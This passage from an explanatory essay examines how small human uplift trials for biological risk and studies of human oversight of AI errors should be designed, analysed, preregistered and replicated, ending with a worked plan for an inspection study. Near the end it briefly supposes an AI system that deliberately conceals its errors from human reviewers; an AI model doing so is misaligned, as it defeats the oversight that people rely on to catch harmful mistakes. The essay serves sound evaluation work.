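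The company had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The estimate for Opus 4 is below 2.8, but its margin of error extends above that threshold. If the ± figures are standard deviations among about nine people per group, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.7. If they are standard errors, the interval is roughly 0.8 to 7.5.

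The upper threshold, a 5-fold uplift, was also impossible for any model to reach. The comparison group scored 25%, so even a perfect score in the AI group would have been only a 4-fold uplift.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4's result of 2.53 was too close to the limit to rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 protections, and expert testing and automated tests had also shown warning signs. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 became the first model the company released with these protections. That is a reasonable use of an uncertain estimate. The decision to release Sonnet 4 under the lower standard depended more on a small trial being right, though Anthropic also relied on other tests. The interval for Sonnet 4 is about 1.1 to 2.5 if the ± figures are standard deviations, but it extends past 5 if they are standard errors.

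Newer trials involve more expert participants and higher thresholds, but they are still small. Anthropic included two in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview and described three more exercises in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Model and exercise | With AI | Without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, written protocol | 12 biologists | 6 biologists | 4.3 critical failures on average with AI, against a benchmark of fewer than 1.8 |
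| Mythos Preview, written plan | 10 biologists | none | no plan judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
| Mythos 5, chemistry | 7 chemists | 3 chemists | significant uplift reported |
| Mythos 5, written plan | 5 teams of three | none | no plan free of critical gaps |
| Mythos 5, beneficial biology task | 6 biologists, each paired with an AI expert | none | two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

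In the protocol trial, participants using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so people seem to have done better with the newer Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0, about the same as the participants using it.

In the second trial, a single dangerous plan would have counted as a notable capability, and none of the ten participants produced one. But that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%. Anthropic cited the trial, along with the judgement of more than a dozen experts, when it concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for help with new kinds of weapons. The trial adds little support for that conclusion, since it could easily have missed a plan that one person in ten would produce.

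The last exercise in the table had more influence. Anthropic describes it as the strongest evidence from any single test that Mythos 5 might cross that threshold, because the model seemed to cancel out the advantage of specialist knowledge. But if all six teams had been equally good, two or more generalist teams would have beaten every specialist team by chance one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the exercise also cannot show that AI closed the gap. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Such estimates need caution too, because the developers in METR's study were badly wrong about how long their own tasks would take without AI.

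Anthropic restricted Mythos 5's biological abilities to vetted users. It rated the remaining risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

These results are hard to compare because each study measures uplift differently. Anthropic reported the change from 25% to 63% in its 2025 trial as an uplift of 2.5 times. As an odds ratio, the measure Zhang, Knight and colleagues used for their trial, it would have been 5.1. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that organisations define uplift differently and that there are virtually no established standards for evaluating advanced AI.

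### What pulls the estimates up or down

Whether to test novices or experts depends partly on who poses the threat. There are far more novices, but each expert is more likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of success and ten experts each have a 20% chance. An AI that doubles the novices' chances adds one expected success, and so does an AI that multiplies the experts' chances by only 1.5, to 30%. This comparison depends on how many people in each group would try, which trials do not measure.

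"Novice" also covers a wide range of backgrounds. Half of the Active Site participants studied or worked in biology-related fields. OpenAI's students were more educated and experienced than the company had intended, so it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

Participants who use AI badly will make it look less helpful than it could be. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People who used AI more did not do significantly better on the one task where the researchers could test this. This is only weak evidence that skill with AI doesn't help, because people who are struggling may also ask more questions. Pairing each biologist with an AI expert, as Anthropic did in 2026, reduces the problem, but the result then applies to pairs rather than to people working alone.

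A determined person could also spend far longer than a volunteer. In OpenAI's study, the median participant finished five tasks in about three hours. More time might help people get more from the AI or let those without it catch up, so it could raise or lower uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance. It also warns that people in the comparison group may use AI outside the study or see AI-written text in search results, which would make uplift look smaller. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices, but four of the 76 people in its no-AI group still reported using AI occasionally.

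Active Site and Anthropic tested models with safeguards switched off. Their results probably overstate how much the public product would help someone, but this is the right test for deciding whether the product needs safeguards. A trial with safeguards switched on tests whether they work.

Harmless stand-in tasks allow a large trial, but they leave out parts of the real problem. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. The trial may therefore have missed difficulties that AI would help with, or difficulties that would stop people whether or not they had AI. Studies that use written plans leave out practical work, which may be where AI helps least. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

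The need for practical skill may not keep novices from succeeding. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the Active Site participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, but that 2026 models give more accurate advice. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues (2026) argue from their own laboratory experience that a lack of such experience is a weak safeguard.

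The Active Site result therefore applies to models that were already out of date when it appeared in February 2026. As in METR's software trials, the tools changed faster than researchers could test them. Better advice from newer models may not lead to more success, since the Oxford medical trial showed how much information can be lost between a chatbot and its user. But the upper limit on uplift from mid-2025 models doesn't apply to their successors, and only a new trial with people can establish a limit for those.

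### The case for small trials

Developers have practical reasons for keeping trials small. OpenAI points out that each repetition of a realistic study exposes more people to dangerous information, and that vetting, security and pay are expensive. It also argues that missing a real effect when testing for danger can be far worse than a false alarm, while most statistical methods are designed to prevent false alarms.

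Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that written plans are imperfect proxies for real attacks, but argues that its trials still show AI could plausibly help a malicious novice more than the internet does. Anthropic's first laboratory trial, in 2024, had only eight people and found no uplift. The company was not reassured, because everyone had done well on the basic tasks with or without AI, so it helped fund the larger Active Site trial.

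*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another small study and goes further, arguing that statistical power and formal tests do not make sense for uplift research. It argues that researchers should instead describe how AI changes people's behaviour, because nobody currently uses these studies to make a single go/no-go decision.

Detailed observation is valuable. The Active Site conversations, for example, revealed errors by the models that the success rates could not. But Anthropic had already compared the result of a trial with 8 to 10 people per group against a numerical limit when deciding how to release two models. The margin of error matters when a company uses a result this way. Walsh argues that the RAND and OpenAI studies were too limited to be conclusive and should mainly guide further research.

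The need to limit dangerous information is a good reason to keep realistic planning trials small, but a weaker one when researchers can use harmless stand-ins, as Active Site did with 153 people. If a small trial exaggerates uplift and a company adds unnecessary safeguards, legitimate users lose some access, but many people could die if the trial misses a real uplift and the company leaves the safeguards off. A small trial can therefore be good enough to justify adding safeguards and still be far too weak to justify leaving them off.

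## Standards for evidence that supports a safety claim

If a company believes that people will catch its AI system's errors, it may release the system with fewer other safeguards. Experiments give some reason to doubt that belief. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overruled an AI adviser in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they overruled was correct. If the four groups were of similar size, the adviser was wrong about 25% of the time, and people caught only about 39% of its errors while rejecting 28% of its correct advice. More detailed displays led people to accept correct advice more often, but did not detectably help them spot wrong advice.

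A study has to meet several standards to support the claim "people with this AI catch its errors." Few of the experiments described so far meet all of them.

### A plan and a sample size fixed in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypothesis, main measure, rules for excluding data and planned analysis before they collect results. This prevents them from picking whichever analysis gives the best result. With five independent measures to choose from, researchers have a 23% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the AI has no effect. Exclusions can also change the result. In the 2019 *Overcooked* study, one of the two main comparisons lost significance when the researchers put the excluded games back.

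Guidelines such as those in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommend preregistration, but it has been rare. *Apéritif*, which introduces a tool for writing such plans, found preregistrations in 32 of 2,874 papers (1.1%) from the 2018–2021 meetings of CHI, the human-computer interaction conference. A registered report is stricter, because referees review the plan before data collection starts. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023) noted in *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies* that more than 300 journals offered this format, none of them in human-computer interaction. Practice is better in some AI evaluations. The Active Site biology trial registered its main outcome, and teams in the Hanabi challenge must register before they test an agent with its human proxies.

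Preregistration costs little money, though waiting for referees can delay a study. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

Researchers should base the sample size on the smallest effect that would change the decision. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors without a new tool, and each person in the study makes one judgement. Researchers need about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, and nearly 1,500 for a rise to 65%. Equivalence tests can also need large samples.

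Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of AI systems that explain their outputs. They found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size, and that studies that gave one tended to have larger samples. In 68.2% of the papers, the researchers drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general. Even a stated calculation can be wrong. *An evaluation of reproducibility and errors in published sample size calculations* warns that the default option in G*Power, a popular program for these calculations, can produce samples that are too small for experiments that combine within- and between-participant comparisons.

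### People, tasks and agents as samples

A claim about reviewers in general has to hold for people, tasks and sometimes AI agents that were not in the study. Analysts can allow for this with a mixed-effects model, which splits each result into parts:

result = average + effect of the condition + person + task + agent + chance

The person part is how far someone's results lie above or below the average, and the task and agent parts work the same way. The analyst estimates how widely each part varies, then uses those variances to work out how precise the average is. If everyone meets a random selection of tasks and agents, the standard error of the average is roughly

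√(V₁/people + V₂/tasks + V₃/agents + V₄/observations)

where V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the variances between people, tasks and agents, and V₄ is the variance that remains. Each term shrinks only when its own number grows, so recruiting more people cannot make up for having too few tasks or agents.

Riedl and Weidmann have already treated both people and questions as samples in their reanalysis of experiments on AI advice, and Strouse and colleagues included a term for each *Overcooked* player. Agents are usually the most expensive to sample, because each one may need its own training run. A company making a claim about a single released model can leave out the agent term, but the claim then covers only that version.

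### The right participants, with time to practise

The participants must resemble the people the claim is about. Hanabi beginners and experts did best with different partners, so an average over both groups would be misleading about each. Peters and Carman point out that people with a technical background respond differently to AI explanations, and recommend that researchers ask participants about their background. This can be expensive when a claim is about specialists. A study of hospital software needs doctors or nurses, who cost much more than online volunteers and have less time.

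Participants also need enough time with the system for their habits to settle. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They define four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Doctors get 70% of diagnoses right without a tool, 80% on their first day with it, and 74% after three months of use. If the hospital then takes the tool away, they get 65%.

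| Effect | Comparison at the same point in time | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | first use against no use | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | long use against first use | 74 − 80 = −6 |
| Global | long use against no use | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Skilling | tool removed after long use, against no use | 65 − 70 = −5 |

The example assumes that doctors who never get the tool stay at 70%. A one-day trial would show the 10-point gain but not the decline or the loss of skill.

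Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start using it at staggered times and the rest stop using it at staggered times. Switching the tool on and off at random for each case gives biased estimates when habits from assisted cases carry over into unassisted ones. The new design avoids this bias, but it splits participants among more patterns of use, so its estimates are less precise. It also assumes the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, which is hard to guarantee for a chatbot that its developer keeps updating.

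### Checked stand-ins and questionnaires

Researchers who use human proxies or simulated users to support a safety claim should first compare them with people. They should test the same AI systems with both, and compare the size of the differences between systems as well as the systems' ranking. They have to include each kind of user the claim covers, and repeat the comparison when the AI systems change substantially. A simulation therefore saves money only after at least one proper human study.

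Questionnaires also need to be validated, which means showing that their questions measure something consistently and that the answers relate to other measures as expected. Attig and colleagues developed two validated questionnaires for human-AI teamwork in 2026, using data from 409 people. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about a partner, such as whether "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team, the partner and the person's own contribution.

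The data came from 94 Hanabi players, 182 people checking facts with chatbots and 133 drivers using Tesla's trip planner. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.90 for the cooperativity scale in every sample. Hanabi players' ratings also ranked their partners in the predicted order. But the three statements about the person's own contribution had an alpha of only 0.37 to 0.50 among Hanabi players, too low to use as a separate measure. Ratings on the cooperativity scale correlated at 0.74 on average with how competent the partner seemed, so the two overlap considerably.

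These scales measure how cooperating with the AI feels to the person. They take little effort to use and make studies easier to compare, but only the team that developed them has tested them so far. A reviewer may rate an AI system as an excellent teammate and still miss most of its errors, so a claim about oversight needs a direct count of the errors caught.

### Open data and independent replication

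Open data lets other people check the analysis, which has often been impossible in this field. According to *Open Science Practices by Early Career HCI Researchers* (2024), 7% of papers at CHI 2022 shared raw data and 17% shared processed data. *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)* (Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues, 2025) found that most articles in the journal *Human Factors* from those years did not mention any such practice. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) attempted to reproduce the results of every CHI paper that had shared both its data and its analysis code, and fully succeeded with 49% of them.

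Sharing the data requires participants' consent, and someone has to clean and document the files. In a biology trial, participants' conversations with a chatbot may be dangerous to publish, so outside checkers may need controlled access to them.

Reproducing an analysis shows that the numbers follow from the data, but showing that the result recurs requires new participants. Large replication projects give an idea of how often results recur. In the best-known one, a psychology project published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recounts.

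A larger project called SCORE covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the project's retests of 274 claims from 164 papers, which usually had more than a 99% chance of detecting the original effect. With each paper weighted equally, 49.3% replicated with a significant result in the original direction, and 9.7% gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

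The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. In an experiment with two equal groups, those correlations correspond to differences of about 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting the smaller difference takes about six times as many people, so a follow-up study planned around a typical published effect would often be far too small.

The success rate also depends on the definition of success. The SCORE researchers applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, which is a good reason to define success before a replication starts. They retested only positive results, so some decline was to be expected. None of these rates applies directly to studies of human-AI teams, which have had too few replications to calculate one.

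Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues cite a review of 891 studies in human-computer interaction, 3% of which tried to replicate an earlier result. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 8.6% in the journal *Human Factors*. About three-quarters of those replications shared at least one author with the original study.

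Direct replications of human-AI experiments are hard to find. *Selecting a study for replication* cites one by Jung and Seiter (2021), who repeated an experiment from a well-known 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion". The term refers to people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The experiment tested whether people would rely on an algorithm's forecasts, not whether a person and an AI system perform better together. Attig and colleagues' Hanabi study, which comes closer to team performance, extends the same group's earlier pilot with more people, but also with revised questionnaires.

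Other work that looks like replication reused existing data. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues and confirmed that explanations brought no significant improvement. This reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but any chance result in the original data would reappear. No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the main *Overcooked*, Hanabi, software, medical or biology experiments described above.

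### Why replication is expensive, and how it could cost less

Many of these experiments use custom software that nobody else has. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) says he asked many authors for their data and materials and received them promptly in about 20% of cases. He doesn't expect a wave of failed replications like psychology's, because rebuilding a special-purpose AI system costs too much for anyone to try.

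AI coding tools may weaken that argument. *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026) proposes using them to rebuild study software from published descriptions. But those descriptions often leave things out. When 12 social scientists used the tool by Liu and colleagues to turn familiar studies into runnable programs, they had to review 98 points the tool flagged, about eight per study.

Experiments are easier to share when they are designed for it. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) introduces a platform for live experiments with any mix of people and AI agents. A single text file sets out the pages, random assignment, chat rooms, time limits and instructions to the AI. Another laboratory can inspect the file, run it again or change one setting. In one study on the platform, 2,234 people produced advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. Another study on the platform gave some of its 2,500 participants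 AI assistance during negotiations.

These numbers show that large live experiments are feasible. It is not yet clear that other laboratories can easily replicate them, because outside access to Pairit is still in beta. Ju and Aral also co-founded the company that develops the platform. Pairit reduces the cost of building an experiment but not the cost of paying participants, and its AI agents depend on models that OpenAI or Anthropic may withdraw.

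### Reporting rules from medicine and guidance for uplift studies

Medical researchers have agreed on what a report about an AI trial must contain. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers must state which version of the AI system they used, how people interacted with it, what expertise users needed and how its output affected decisions. They must also describe any analysis of the system's errors.

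DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the earlier stage, when a few clinicians first use a system with real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, and gives more attention to safety, usability and how users learn. Following either checklist takes little beyond careful record-keeping. But both checklists are rules for reporting, so a trial with too few participants can comply with every item.

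For AI evaluation more broadly, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines, each with a reason and instructions. They draw on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. The solutions they document include standard libraries of tasks and evaluation software with numbered versions, so a later team can tell exactly what an earlier one used.

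### A worked plan

Suppose a company sells a system that judges whether photographs of concrete show a dangerous crack. The system is wrong in 10% of cases. The company claims that trained inspectors who review the system's answers catch at least 70% of its errors.

The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because an inspector who rejected every answer would catch all the errors. The company sets this limit at 7% of correct answers. Among 1,000 photographs, inspectors who just met both limits would correct 70 of the 100 wrong answers and change 63 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of only 7 correct answers.

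The researchers recruit 60 working inspectors who had no part in developing the system. They collect 1,000 photographs, of which the system gets 100 wrong. The study has to use the system's own mistakes because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot. Each inspector practises on 100 other photographs, with feedback. Over the next four weeks, each then reviews 200 photographs drawn at random from the collection, 20 of which the system got wrong. The researchers keep the error rate the same as in normal use because people who expect frequent errors may look harder.

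The researchers expect inspectors to catch 80% of the errors. The variance of a yes-or-no result with that average is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose a pilot suggests that 10% of this variance comes from lasting differences between inspectors, 20% from differences between errors, and the rest from chance. There is no agent term, since the claim concerns one version. With 60 × 20 = 1,200 judgements of wrong answers, the standard error is

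√(0.016/60 + 0.032/100 + 0.112/1,200) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

An analyst who treated the 1,200 judgements as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.2 points. The number of different errors matters as much as the number of people. If all 60 inspectors saw the same 10 errors, the standard error would be about 6 points, and adding more inspectors could not bring it below 5.7.

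The researchers register the following rules, based on 95% confidence intervals:

| Errors caught | Correct answers overruled | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| whole interval above 70% (a result of about 76% or more) | whole interval below 7% | the study supports the claim |
| whole interval below 70% (a result of about 64% or less) | any result | the study refutes the claim |
| any result | whole interval above 7% | the study refutes the claim |
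| any other combination | any other combination | undecided, so the company cannot rely on the claim |

If the true catch rate is 80%, the whole interval has about a 95% chance of falling above 70%. If the true rate is 75%, the chance is less than 50%, so a company that expects to pass only narrowly needs a larger study. A catch rate like the 39% implied by *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would easily refute the claim.

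The report gives the catch rate for each week, because an average of 80% could hide a fall from 88% to 72%. At two minutes per photograph, the inspectors need about 600 hours. Independent engineers also have to establish the right answer for each photograph. A second team then repeats the study with new inspectors and photographs, which roughly doubles the cost.

Even two successful studies would leave some risks unresolved. The average catch rate is weak evidence about the few most dangerous errors, and a claim about those needs test cases that include many more of them. The plan also tests inspectors on ordinary mistakes, so it can't show that they would catch a system that deliberately concealed its errors.

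### When the strict standard is worth its price

The strongest practical objection to such trials is that they are slow. In a post on the lessons of the Active Site trial, published by METR (2026), one of its researchers argues for more in-depth studies but accepts that they often do not fit commercial release cycles. Newer models were already available by the time that trial's results appeared. A company that waited for a full trial and a replication of every version might never release anything, or might release a version that nobody had tested.

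Strict rules can also hinder discovery. Researchers often learn what to measure only by watching people use a system, as the Active Site conversations showed. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* notes that the value of replication remains contested in that field, and argues for the more modest goal of reproducible analyses. Collins suggests that people who build products will drop ideas that do not work, even without a formal replication.

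That kind of filtering works for a feature that users can see failing, but it works badly for human oversight, because a missed error may go unnoticed until it does serious harm. The need for freedom is a good reason to allow exploratory studies, but their authors should label them as exploratory. Peters and Carman found that only 5% of the papers they reviewed described their research as preliminary, pilot or exploratory. Even when CHI papers use the word "pilot", the purpose of the study often remains unclear, as Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"* after examining 904 papers that mention one.

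Medicine has one checklist for early studies and another for full trials, and AI evaluation could do the same. For an early finding, 20 participants and an analysis that was not preregistered can be enough if the researchers report everything they measured, share what they can and limit their conclusions to the people and system they studied. Such a finding, like one from a small biology trial, can justify adding a safeguard but not removing one.

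If a decision to release a model depends on people catching its errors, the evidence needs to meet the full standard, including a replication by people with no stake in the result. Companies can save time by registering one plan, keeping a panel of trained reviewers and repeating the same test with new tasks for each major version. Reviewers who stay on the panel gain experience that new users lack, so each round also needs some newcomers. If the results are not ready by the release date, the company can release the model with its other safeguards and remove those safeguards only if the study supports the claim.
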